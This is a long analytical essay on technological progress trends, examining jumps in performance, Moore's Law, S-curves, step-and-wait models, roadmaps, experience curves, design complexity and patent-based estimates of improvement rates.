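AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound because the researchers went looking for jumps. Of the 38 trends, 53% had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, and 32% had a robust jump equal to more than a century. On average, those large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

The evidence is less widely spread than even the count of ten events suggests. Four of the ten come from three measures of crossing the Atlantic, and the measures for passengers and military payloads largely followed the same record until missiles arrived.

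A less selective sample gives a lower figure. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies chosen roughly at random and found big discontinuities in 4 to 12 of them (8% to 24%), depending on how strictly one counts. Selection bias would produce a gap in this direction, but the two studies define a jump differently, so we can't use the gap to measure that bias. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare on natural and desirable measures. Grace wrote in 2020 that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

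All these percentages are about jumps, so they don't measure how often a new method speeds up progress. With steamships, the rate of progress changed without a jump, and the jump from the argon flash didn't lead to a lasting rate change. Grace's 15 out of 38 doesn't measure this either, because it is the share of *trends* that changed pace at some point. A forecaster needs the share of *technology transitions* that were followed by faster progress. A trend that went through five transitions and sped up at only one would still count as one of the 15.

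To estimate that share, someone would have to list technology transitions without knowing how they turned out, choose a measure for each in advance, and find enough data on both sides. The list would also have to include new methods that failed. A method that starts behind the old one and improves no faster will never overtake it, so it never appears in a record series and rarely becomes famous. If we look only at new methods that started behind and won, such as the steamship, we will almost always find faster improvement, because we have left out the methods that didn't catch up.

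## How successive technologies can form one smooth trend

Vacuum tubes and transistors work on different principles, yet Nordhaus's data show no clear break in the cost of computing when transistors replaced tubes. A trend stays smooth through a change of technology only if performance doesn't leap at the switch and the growth rate afterwards is about the same as before. An explanation of why performance didn't leap may not explain why the growth rate stayed about the same.

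### Switching when the new technology catches up

Most buyers have no reason to adopt a new technology while the old one still does the job better. Suppose the old technology starts at a performance of 1 and improves by 20% a year, while the new one starts at 0.1 and improves by 60% a year.

| Year | Old technology | New technology | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
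| 8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 28 | 28 |
| 16 | 18 | 184 | 184 |

The new technology starts a factor of ten behind and gains on the old one by a factor of 1.6 / 1.2 each year, so it catches up after

ln(10) / (ln 1.6 − ln 1.2) = 8.0 years

Someone who always buys the better product sees no jump in performance, but its yearly growth rate triples from 20% to 60%, so its doubling time falls from 3.8 years to 1.5.

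Switching when the two technologies are equal therefore explains why there is no jump, but not why the growth rate stays constant. By itself, the model predicts that progress will speed up at every transition where the new technology starts behind the old one. Korzekwa describes such speed-ups in other fields, but he sees smooth progress in computing.

The example has no jump because people switch promptly. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, treated a technology that did a job ten times better as the sign that an industry was about to change course. The new technology has a tenfold advantage in year 16. If everyone waited until then to switch, the performance of the machines people bought would jump from 18 to 184. Real buyers switch at different times, which spreads the change over several years, as the overlap of tube and transistor computers in Nordhaus's sample suggests.

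The model also removes jumps only from the measure that buyers use to compare products. If buyers compare cost, they switch when costs are equal, and any other difference between the technologies appears as a jump. This may be why transistors brought a jump in Koomey's energy efficiency series but not in Nordhaus's cost series.

The model also does not apply when a new technology starts out far ahead, as ENIAC did, because buyers never have the chance to switch while the old and new technologies are equally fast.

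The growth rate can stay constant through a switch if the old technology improved much faster early on, so that the new one only restores an earlier pace. It can also stay constant if the new technology slows down soon after it takes over. Both would follow if technologies usually slow down as they age.

### Overlapping S-curves

An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. The usual explanation is that progress is slow while engineers solve basic problems, then speeds up as their success attracts money and researchers. If a successor takes over each time the current technology slows down, several S-curves can together form a fairly straight line on a logarithmic chart.

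Suppose each technology improves performance by a factor *F* over *T* years before the next one takes over. Then

long-run doubling time = 0.693 × *T* / ln(*F*)

If each technology brings a 100-fold improvement over 13 years, the long-run doubling time is 1.96 years, close to the popular version of Moore's Law. If the next technology brought only a 10-fold improvement in the same 13 years, the doubling time would rise to 3.9 years, while a 1,000-fold improvement would reduce it to 1.3 years.

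A constant trend therefore requires each new technology to provide a similar factor of improvement in a similar time. Strictly, only the ratio of ln(*F*) to *T* has to stay the same, so a technology that provided a factor of 10,000 over 26 years would also continue the trend. This arithmetic doesn't explain why the trend would continue, because an S-curve doesn't determine how much improvement the next technology will provide or whether it will be ready on time.

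Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tested whether successive gains are similar, using each year's densest chip from Fairchild and then Intel for 1959 to 2013. They divided the number of transistors by the chip's area so that larger chips alone wouldn't count as progress. When they fitted an exponential with one change of rate, density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. The fit was poor, though, and every data point since 1999 lay above the line.

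A series of S-curves fitted better than a plain exponential. Burg and Ausubel found six pulses of growth. In each pulse, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A tenfold gain every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, the same rate as the plain exponential since the 1970s. A forecaster with one measurement per decade could easily mistake these pulses for steady growth.

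The next table compares the pulses. The gain is how many times higher each plateau is than the one before, and the implied doubling time is how long each doubling would take if growth had continued at a constant rate since the previous midpoint.

| Midpoint of pulse | Gain over previous plateau | Years since previous midpoint | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 19-fold | 6 | 1.4 years |
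| 1980 | 8-fold | 8 | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | 11-fold | 11 | 3.2 years |
| 1999 | 22-fold | 8 | 1.8 years |
| 2008 | about 15-fold | 9 | 2.3 years |

The last gain is based on a final plateau of about ten million transistors per square millimetre. The paper's table of the six pulses gives a value almost 900 times higher, but this is surely a misprint because it lies far outside its confidence interval.

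The gains are similar in size, which is roughly what the S-curve explanation requires, but they differ enough that the implied doubling time varies by more than a factor of two.

The pulses may be partly a product of the method. Burg and Ausubel found them with an algorithm that looked for a steep rise followed by several nearly flat years, and six S-curves have 18 adjustable parameters for at most 55 yearly data points. The six-pulse model still scored better than the exponential on a measure that penalises extra parameters (−46 against −26, where lower is better), so the unevenness is probably real. However, the data come from one company at a time. The density of a company's chips rises in steps because it introduces a new manufacturing process only every few years. The industry as a whole may have progressed more evenly if competitors took their steps in different years.

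All six pulses also belong to the era of silicon integrated circuits. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link them to changes such as a new type of transistor in 1964, silicon gates around 1971 and ultraviolet laser lithography (a way of printing finer circuit patterns) in the 1990s. These are improvements to one technology, so they can't show whether tubes and transistors supplied similar gains. But they suggest that progress within one technology can consist of many smaller S-curves. If so, a slowdown is weak evidence that the whole technology is near its limit.

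### Steps and waits

Marketing researchers Sood and Tellis dispute that technologies follow S-curves at all. They describe improvement as sporadic, with long periods of no progress and occasional large gains. In one of their examples, from electric lighting, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. A large improvement then put gas discharge back in front. A manager who relied on the S-curve theory would have taken the stagnation as a sign that the technology had matured, and given up on it.

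Sood and Tellis later worked with two statisticians to turn this description into a forecasting model called Step And Wait (Sood, James and colleagues 2012, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*). In this model, performance stays flat for a random time, rises by a random amount, and then stays flat again. The model estimates each technology's typical step size and waiting time partly from that technology's past and partly from the behaviour of other technologies.

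Researchers tested the Step And Wait model on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, car batteries, monitors, printers, computer memory and data transfer. They hid the last five years of each technology's record and compared each model's predictions with what happened. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional models, including standard S-curves. Neither Moore's Law nor Kryder's Law, a similar rule for hard disks, held for all the technologies in even one market.

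The steps that Sood and colleagues found are good evidence against forecasting from a single smooth curve, but weaker evidence that progress itself is jerky. They recorded the best product on the market each year and counted any improvement, however small, as a step. Such a series is flat between product launches even if engineers make steady progress in the laboratory.

Irregular steps can produce a smooth trend if there are enough of them. If a technology's steps in log performance average *J* and the waits between them average *W* years, its long-run logarithmic growth rate is *J* / *W*. Suppose the steps are independent and the standard deviation of their size is about equal to the mean. The total gain from four steps will then typically differ from its expected value by about 50%, but the total from 100 steps will differ by only about 10%. Computers improve through many separate changes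 to their processors, memory, disks and design, so much of the irregularity should average out. A measure such as the top speed of Atlantic liners has fewer steps, so its trend should look rougher.

Averaging removes scatter, but the growth rate stays constant only if the average step and the average wait don't change. Sood and colleagues found that they do change, with more recent technologies generally improving faster than older ones. They also found that technologies in the same market tended to resemble each other. If each new technology improves faster than the last, the long trend will curve upward on a logarithmic chart, as the six series of Nagy and colleagues did.

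### Jumping before the old technology runs out

S-curves and step models give little indication of when people will move to the next technology. The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argued in 2017 that companies manage this timing by switching when the current technology reaches diminishing returns. In their view, this keeps the industry on the fast part of some S-curve most of the time, which is why computing has grown exponentially for so long.

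Their model starts with adoption. Suppose *n* people out of a possible *N* use a technology, and each user persuades others at a rate *a*. The number of users then grows by

*a* × *n* × (1 − *n* / *N*)

each year. The proportional growth rate is *a* × (1 − *n* / *N*), so it is 90% of its starting value once a tenth of the possible users have joined and half its starting value once half have. A company that jumps to a new product at the halfway point can return to fast growth in sales.

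But the equation describes the number of users, not the technology's performance, and a product can spread quickly without improving. The equation therefore doesn't justify applying the same pattern to performance, as Denning and Lewis do. Even if performance does follow S-curves, switching technologies at the right moment keeps the growth rate constant only if the next technology has caught up by then and improves as fast as the old one did.

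The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law. If chip prices stay the same, the industry needs a market at least twice as large to pay for each new generation of factories. Growth in performance therefore depends on growth in sales, and cheaper computing helps increase sales by making new uses affordable. This demand is for computing in general, so it can continue after the technology that first created it is replaced. For example, there were already customers for faster and cheaper computers when transistors arrived.

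Denning and Lewis's main recent example of a jump is the move to several cores per processor after clock speeds levelled off. They call it enormously effective. Burg and Ausubel doubt that adding cores can keep doubling performance, because only some tasks can be split efficiently across cores.

Who is right depends on the work. Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. If people use the extra cores to process more data instead, and the sequential part doesn't grow, the work done in the same time rises by a factor of

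*s* + (1 − *s*) × *n*

where *s* is the sequential fraction and *n* the number of cores. This is Gustafson's law. With a tenth of the work sequential, eight cores do 7.3 times as much, compared with 4.7 times under Amdahl's law. The SPEC results fit both views, since extra cores kept up progress on many tasks at once for longer than on single tasks.

### Roadmaps and self-fulfilling targets

Industries can also make progress steady by planning for it. In the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry began publishing a roadmap of the improvements it would need to keep Moore's Law going. This was followed by an international version, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to Schubert's *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie* (2007), the global industry used it to coordinate the development of chip manufacturing.

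To produce smaller transistors, a chip maker needs many other companies to supply lithography machines that print finer patterns, chemicals that work with those machines, and equipment that can detect smaller defects. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it finishes two years early and holds up everyone else if it finishes two years late. A shared timetable reduces both risks. It also turns the forecast into a target, because each company expects its competitors to meet the date and would fall behind if it didn't.

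van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that his law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Sood and colleagues report that Moore had earlier said companies invested heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors.

Unlike S-curves, targets explain why the growth rate should stay near one particular value. If companies aim for a doubling every two years, they will push harder when they fall behind and have less reason to hurry when they are ahead. A roadmap could therefore slow progress in easy years as well as speed it up in hard ones. It can also change the pace, as it may have done when the product cycle shortened in the mid-1990s.

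However, most of this record is older than the roadmaps. Moore published his first forecast in 1965, after transistors had replaced vacuum tubes in new computers, so no target based on Moore's Law could have smoothed that transition, although competition between computer makers might have.

A target also cannot overcome a physical limit. Heat stopped the growth of clock speeds three years before the roadmap's 2007 edition, which made much more pessimistic projections about power than earlier editions. The industry eventually gave up the timetable. *Looking to the Future* describes the last planned report of the international roadmap, which a broader roadmap for devices and systems was to replace.

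Many of the trends also shared a technical cause. In *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*, Allan, an Intel engineer, attributes most of the industry's improvements to its ability to keep shrinking the smallest features on a chip. This can't explain continuity with vacuum tubes, which weren't made by printing patterns on silicon.

### The growing research effort behind a steady trend

If companies aim at a fixed rate of progress, the difficulty of reaching it should show up in what they spend. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at how much research it takes to sustain growth in several industries. They split growth into two parts:

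growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means growth per researcher. For Moore's Law, they found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the yearly decline as about 6.8%.

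The trend was therefore smooth because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Bloom and colleagues present this as a general pattern, in which growth stays exponential because research effort rises fast enough to offset falling productivity.

If density doubles every two years and research productivity falls by 6.8% a year, each doubling makes the next one about 15% harder. If the number of researchers then stopped growing, and difficulty depended on the progress already made, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before. After five doublings, or a little over 13 years, the doubling time would have risen from two years to four. A forecaster who looked only at the density series would have no warning of the slowdown.

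Some of those researchers presumably worked on other goals, such as lower power use, so research aimed at density alone may have lost less of its productivity. The study also doesn't explain why effort and difficulty cancelled out so closely. One possible reason is that companies had targets, and a company that expects to miss a date can hire more engineers. Another is that growing sales gave the industry the money to hire them.

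The result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the S-curve account. If every new process brought a fresh supply of easy improvements, research productivity should have recovered each time. It may have recovered briefly after some of Burg and Ausubel's pulses, but over the whole period it fell far more than it recovered. All of this evidence comes from silicon chips, so it is an open question whether a technology that works on another principle would make improvements easier to find again.

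### Experience curves

The explanations so far treat progress as something that happens over time. An experience curve relates it to production instead. It says that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number of units made so far, and *b* sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies cost by 2^(−*b*), so when *b* is 0.515, cost falls by 30% per doubling.

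Walden Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, used this idea to explain Moore's Law in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*. He treats a transistor as the latest version of the on/off switch and claims that the cost per switch has followed one experience curve from mechanical switches through vacuum tubes to transistors. He expects the curve to continue after silicon, whatever device comes next. If he is right, forecasters can predict the cost per switch from the total number of switches made, and changes in technology hardly matter.

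Rhines supports the claim with a chart but reports no statistical fit and no data for separate periods. A chart of cost against cumulative output on logarithmic axes can hide large departures from the line, for the same reasons as Kurzweil's chart can.

There is also a deeper problem. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at a logarithmic rate *g*. Substituting this into the formula gives

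cost at time *t* = initial cost × exp(−*b* × *g* × *t*)

Cost then also falls exponentially over time. If output doubles every year and each doubling cuts cost by 30%, a chart of cost against time and a chart of cost against output show the same straight line. We can't tell from the data whether cost fell because people made more switches or because progress cut it by 30% a year regardless of output. Falling cost could also have raised output, since cheaper switches sell in larger numbers.

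The two explanations make different predictions only when the growth rate of output changes. If cumulative output began to double every two years instead of every year, the experience curve would predict that cost falls by 16% a year, while the time trend would still predict 30%. Wars, gluts and recessions might provide a test, but prices also move for other reasons at those times. Unsurprisingly, then, Nagy, Farmer and Trancik found that the two explanations fitted past data about equally well.

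The trend also depends on what counts as a switch. Rhines includes memory bits as well as the transistors that perform logic. By his figures, memory grew from half of all switches made to 99.6% within 20 years. The average cost per switch therefore became almost entirely the cost of memory, which he says was falling faster than the cost of logic. As with Coyle and Hampton's index, an overall trend can stay steady because the mix of things it measures changes, and cheaper memory does little for someone who wants a faster processor.

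The most important question about technology transitions is whether experience carries over from the old technology to the new. A company that has made a thousand units of something new will have doubled its cumulative output ten more times once it has made about a million. An industry that has already made a billion units must reach about a trillion to do the same. If costs fall 30% with each doubling, both would cut their costs about 35-fold, but the new technology would usually get there much sooner. We should therefore expect faster progress after a transition if each technology builds up its own experience from zero, and the smooth curve that Rhines describes if all switches count toward one running total.

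The same formula can therefore explain both of Korzekwa's patterns. Korzekwa suggests that experience curves may explain the burst of progress after a new technology appears, but he isn't sure they explain decades of faster progress, as with steamships. Rhines's version works only if experience making vacuum tubes counted fully towards making transistors. Some of it surely did, because engineers already knew how to design circuits and computers, but skill in sealing glass tubes helps little in purifying semiconductors. To find out how much carried over, someone would have to plot the costs of tubes and transistors, each against its own production total. Korzekwa proposed a similar check for steamships, using the number of ships built or voyages completed, but had not carried it out when he wrote.

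## Why some new technologies improve faster than the old ones

Experience curves can explain a burst of progress after a new technology appears. But for more than half a century, transatlantic steamships kept improving faster than sailing ships had, which requires a longer-lasting cause.

### Easy improvements to a first version

Korzekwa attributes the initial burst to the poor quality of most first versions. Inventors who want to make something work at all concentrate on a few features and neglect the rest. For example, engineers trying to get a First World War bomber across the Atlantic needed range and could give up the ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman probably won the race to build a laser because his rivals had chosen more practical designs, which were harder to get right. Once a crude device works, engineers can improve the features its inventors neglected and learn from seeing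 it in use.

A simple model shows why such a burst fades. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, begin with a single part whose cost can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Engineers keep trying random new versions and adopt one only if it is cheaper. When the current version costs 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, but when it costs 0.01, only one in 100 does. After *t* attempts the average cost is

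1 / (1 + *t*)

On average, the first attempt halves the cost, the second halving takes two more attempts, and the tenth takes 512. If engineers make the same number of attempts each year, progress slows down. It stays exponential only if the number of attempts per year also grows exponentially.

Korzekwa offers only guesses about the longer accelerations in steamships and telecommunications. These technologies may have had unusually many possible improvements, and their use may have grown enough to exploit them. Or steam power may have sped up the whole economy, which then helped shipbuilders.

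The atomic bomb doesn't fit this explanation well. Its designers needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material to work with, so they solved many practical problems before the first test. We would therefore expect them to have left fewer easy improvements than most inventors do. Yet the first devices were huge and yielded about 25 kilotons, and within ten years weapons designers had fitted a 15-kiloton warhead into an artillery shell.

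### Headroom

The bomb also had the advantage of headroom, the factor by which a technology can still improve before it reaches a limit. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of plutonium would release more energy than ten million kilograms of TNT. The bomb of 1945 released the energy of about 4,500 kilograms of TNT for each kilogram of its own weight, so designers could still improve it by a factor of more than 2,000. Chemical explosives only rearrange the bonds between atoms, which store far less energy than the nucleus.

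A new physical principle can therefore move a limit by several orders of magnitude. This makes fast progress possible, but someone still has to find the improvements and pay for the search. For example, no known law of physics stops a light source from getting hotter than the argon flash of 1943, yet hot light sources barely improved in the next 60 years.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) illustrates the difference with a simulation that treats invention as the combination of existing ideas. The simulation starts with a few basic ideas, each of which uses a natural effect, such as the reflection that keeps light inside a glass fibre. In each time step, every idea has on average one chance to combine with another, and a quarter of the attempts succeed, so the stock of ideas grows by 12.5% per step.

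If no combination can use the same basic idea twice, five basic ideas allow 31 combinations, ten allow 1,023 and 20 allow about a million. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. In the simulation, science occasionally adds new basic ideas. When Basnet and Magee started with five basic ideas and made new ones rare, the simulated inventors kept running out of combinations, and the logarithmic growth rate fell from about 0.12 per step to between 0.04 and 0.06.

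Starting with 20 basic ideas instead of 10 multiplied the headroom by about 1,000 but left the growth rate at about 0.12. This follows from the simulation's setup, so it is not evidence about real inventions. It does show that too little headroom can hold progress back, even if extra headroom doesn't speed it up.

### Parts that depend on one another

The design of a machine could affect the growth rate more directly. McNerney and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2011, extended their model to machines with many parts. Each attempt now goes as follows:

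1. An engineer picks a part at random.
2. Changing it also changes the cost of every part that depends on it.
3. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of all the affected parts falls.

Suppose a part costs 0.1 and nothing else depends on it. A random new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If changing it also changes a second part that costs 0.1, the change saves money only if the two new costs add up to less than 0.2, which has a 2% chance. With three such parts, the chance is 0.45%.

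In the long run, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts:

cost ∝ attempts^(−α), where α = 1 / (γ × *d*)

Here *d* is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. When γ is 1, the formula gives these results:

| Parts affected by each change (*d*) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Total gain from 1,000 times as many attempts |
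|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 32-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 10-fold |
| 6 | 11% | 3-fold |

The formula doesn't include the total number of parts, so a machine with thousands of parts can eventually improve as fast as one with ten if each change affects equally few parts in both.

The parts of real machines differ in how many other parts they affect. Each part improves mainly through changes to whichever of the parts affecting it disturbs the fewest others. The part that improves most slowly comes to account for most of the machine's cost and determines how fast the whole machine improves. If there is only one such part, cost falls in rare, large steps, but if many parts improve equally slowly, it falls smoothly.

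If the total number of attempts grows at a logarithmic rate *g*, performance per dollar grows at *g* / (γ × *d*). With *g* at 30% a year and γ at 1, a technology with *d* = 3 improves by 10% a year and one with *d* = 2 by 15%. A less entangled design, which has a lower *d*, therefore raises the growth rate for as long as effort keeps growing, while easy early improvements can't sustain a higher rate.

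This could also explain why transistors did not visibly speed up the fall in computing costs. Engineers could replace tubes with transistors and keep much of a computer's logical design, so changing one part may have affected about as many other parts as before. To check this, someone would have to map the dependencies between parts in both kinds of machine.

Some functions are easier to divide into independent parts than others. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared chips with machines that carry large amounts of power. In those machines, parts have to match one another to transfer energy efficiently, and waste heat from one part affects the others. Chips process information at low power, so designers can isolate the parts almost completely. That advantage has since shrunk, because heat now limits how many parts of a chip can run at full speed at once.

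### Testing the link between complexity and progress

The model is highly simplified: its engineers search at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts and never redesign the links between parts. McNerney and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure γ separately, and that researchers would need a stand-in for the number of attempts, such as production or research spending.

Basnet and Magee (2017) made the first empirical test in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. Few detailed maps exist of how the parts of a technology depend on one another, so they used the text of patents to estimate how much the parts interfere. They took the 100 or so most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies and counted six words or word stems that often signal such problems, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". They dropped "problem" because inventors often used it to describe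 an opportunity.

Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. When Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random groups of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

Superconductors are a counterexample. Their patents contain some of the fewest such words, but *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates that superconductors improve by only 9.5% a year, compared with 36% for processor chips. The test also compares different technologies, so it can't show that the same technology would improve faster if engineers made its parts more independent.

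### Shrinking parts and adding channels

How much engineers gain from each change also depends on geometry. In Basnet and Magee's model, performance varies with some dimension of the device, raised to a power *A*. The growth rate is then

growth rate = *K* × *A* / *d*

where *K* is the growth rate of the general stock of ideas. They take the minus sign out of *A* for devices that work better when smaller.

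Larger blast furnaces provide more capacity per dollar because capacity rises with a furnace's volume, while cost rises roughly with its surface area. Capacity per dollar therefore rises in proportion to the furnace's width, and *A* is 1. In figures collected by the economist Bela Gold, doubling a furnace's capacity raised its cost by 60%, so capacity per dollar rose by 25%, close to the 26% expected from the geometry.

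For chips, *A* is about 3. If transistors become 10% narrower, about 23% more of them fit on the same area, and each can switch about 11% faster. Together, these gains raise computing per unit of volume by 37%, whereas a furnace that is 10% wider gains only 10%. Shrinking can also continue for much longer than growing, because engineers can make a transistor a thousand times narrower but can't build a blast furnace a thousand times wider.

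Laser builders had a similar advantage. Intensity is energy divided by duration and area, so a pulse that lasts a tenth as long and is a tenth as wide is 1,000 times as intense for the same energy.

Basnet and Magee's evidence for this part of the model is thin. They compare only two technologies, and they say a proper test would need at least ten. Chips improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and *A* is at least three times as large for chips, which leaves a factor of about two for other causes.

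Hard disks show that geometry can't be the whole explanation. Engineers always raised density by making the magnetic regions smaller, so *A* hardly changed, yet density grew by anywhere from 7% to 100% a year. A favourable exponent means that each reduction in size brings a larger improvement, but it doesn't determine how quickly engineers make those reductions.

Some technologies improve by adding channels that work in parallel. One optical fibre can carry many colours of light, each with its own signal, and modern DNA sequencing machines read huge numbers of fragments at once. The channels depend little on one another, and they share expensive equipment. If the shared equipment costs $100 and each channel costs $1, a single channel costs $101 in total, but with 100 channels the cost per channel falls to $2, a gain of about 50-fold. Adding more channels can never bring that cost below $1,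 so further progress eventually requires cheaper channels. Adding cores to a processor brings smaller gains because the parts of a program that can't run in parallel limit the speedup, which is known as Amdahl's law.

### Predicting improvement rates from patents

Christopher Magee's group at MIT has also tried to predict improvement rates without identifying their causes. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found a correlation of 0.76 between a technology's improvement rate and the number of citations its patents receive in their first three years. They reported that the measure seemed to work for more than ten years ahead.

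*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* uses a later version of this method, based on how central a patent is in the network of citations. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Fast-improving technologies may have central patents because they draw more ideas from other fields. The researchers score each patent from 0 to 1 after correcting for its age and field. They fitted this equation to 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, where *X* is the technology's average score:

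estimated rate ≈ exp(6.22 × *X* − 4.97)

The equation leaves out a small statistical correction. An average score of 0.5 gives a rate of about 15% a year, and a score of 0.6 gives about 29%. Small errors in *X* therefore cause large errors in the estimate.

Centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate, so it accounts for about 64% of the variation. Triulzi and Magee list measured and estimated rates for all 30 technologies. The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of them, although the researchers fitted the equation to these same technologies. For electronic computers, the estimate is three times the measured rate.

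Their list also provides a rough test of whether the method can identify which of two technologies that do similar jobs improves faster. The rates below are logarithmic.

| Older and newer technology | Measured rates per year | Rates estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Copper and optical telecommunications | 14% and 65% | 18% and 38% |
| Incandescent lamps and LEDs | 5% and 36% | 10% and 28% |
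| Magnetic and optical data storage | 32% and 27% | 23% and 40% |
| Batteries and capacitors | 7% and 15% | 12% and 9% |

The method correctly predicts which technology improves faster in the first two pairs, though it underestimates the difference, and it predicts the wrong one in the other two. The two rates in a pair do not always use the same measure. For example, the rate for copper uses data speed per dollar, while the rate for fibre also counts distance. Four pairs are too few to establish how reliable the method is, but these results are a reason not to use it to choose between two particular technologies.

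The researchers then applied the equation to 1,757 technologies, which together cover 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015. The average estimated rate was 19% a year, and more than four fifths were below 25%. The highest was 229%, for network management software. That is over three times the fastest measured rate among the 30 technologies, so it is unknown whether the equation still holds at rates that high.

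A more serious limitation for forecasting new technologies is that the method needs three years of citations after a patent is granted, although an earlier version avoids the wait by scoring the older patents that new ones cite. The survey also leaves out fields with fewer than 100 patents, and the researchers acknowledge that these may include some important emerging technologies. Finally, the method assigns each technology one constant rate, so it can't show how a new read head affects the growth of disk density.

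### Money and demand

New technologies often attract a surge of money, which could speed up progress even if they were no easier to improve than the old ones. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, such a surge raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose engineers have made 100 attempts a year for ten years and γ × *d* is 1. Performance then grows about 10% a year, because the year's 100 attempts add a tenth to the 1,000 already made. If a government triples the effort, growth rises to 30%. But if effort stays at 300 attempts a year, growth falls to 7.5% within ten years, because the total has reached 4,000.

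The number of patents in a field is a rough measure of effort. Across the 1,757 technologies, it explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates, and the researchers conclude that ideas from other fields matter more than effort within a field. However, they estimated those rates from patents, using a method that partly corrects for the size of each field. *Correction* (Benson and Magee, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.38 between measured rates and what is apparently the plain number of patents, which would explain about 14% of the variation. Effort therefore seems to matter somewhat more than the larger survey suggests.

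War offers a better test because governments order more weapons for military reasons, so higher production is less likely to be a result of falling costs. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a 2020 study by Lafond and colleagues of American military production in the Second World War. They found that growing production experience and a time trend unrelated to production contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Wartime demand therefore explains only about half of the fall, though wartime research may have contributed to the other half.

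Wartime military funding helped create both the argon flash, a hot light source, and ENIAC, an early computer. Hot light sources then stagnated while the cost of computing kept falling, so that funding can't explain the difference. Computers had many more paying users and many more parts for engineers to improve.

A lasting rise in spending doesn't guarantee faster progress. The number of researchers needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, but progress didn't speed up to match. To judge whether an acceleration came from a better technology or a surge of money, forecasters can check whether progress slows once spending levels off. For example, transatlantic cable capacity stagnated after the dot-com boom, so money probably caused much of the earlier acceleration.

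### The causes in five technologies

The next table applies the proposed causes to five new technologies. Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units in DNA. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the number of units read per dollar rose 29% a year, but the data have only seven points and end in 2004, shortly before machines that read very many fragments at once came onto the market.

| Cause | Optical fibre | Lasers | Sequencing | Disk heads | Transistor |
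|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy early improvements | Possible; first systems were already competitive | Likely; the first laser was very dim | Evidence missing | Possible; no study separates them | Possible, but cost fell no faster |
| Headroom | Large | Very large; source temperature is no limit | Likely; no estimate | Yes, until magnetic grains became too small | Large, but cost fell no faster |
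| More independent parts | Some support; copper patents had more problem words | Evidence missing | Evidence missing; excluded from the word count | Evidence missing | Evidence missing; perhaps little change from tubes |
| Shrinking or added channels | Yes, through more colours; share of gain unknown | Yes, through shorter and narrower pulses; share unknown | Yes, through parallel reading; share unknown | Yes, but older heads also used smaller bits | Yes, mainly later on integrated circuits |
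| Money and demand | Strong for ocean cables in the late 1990s | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Strong, but demand already existed |

Headroom is the easiest cause to recognise in advance. By 1960, a physicist could have calculated that a laser beam might become far more intense than sunlight. Before the first working laser, though, it was much harder to predict which design would succeed. According to Korzekwa, few of the researchers competing to build one expected the winning design to work. Headroom alone would also have been a misleading guide to the transistor, which had plenty of it but did not visibly speed up the fall in the cost of computing.

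Engineers could in principle have compared how much the parts of the old and new designs depended on each other, but nobody has published such a comparison for any of the five transitions. Observers can see early on how much is being spent on a new technology, but not how long the spending will last. It is also hard to tell how many easy improvements a technology offers until someone has made them.

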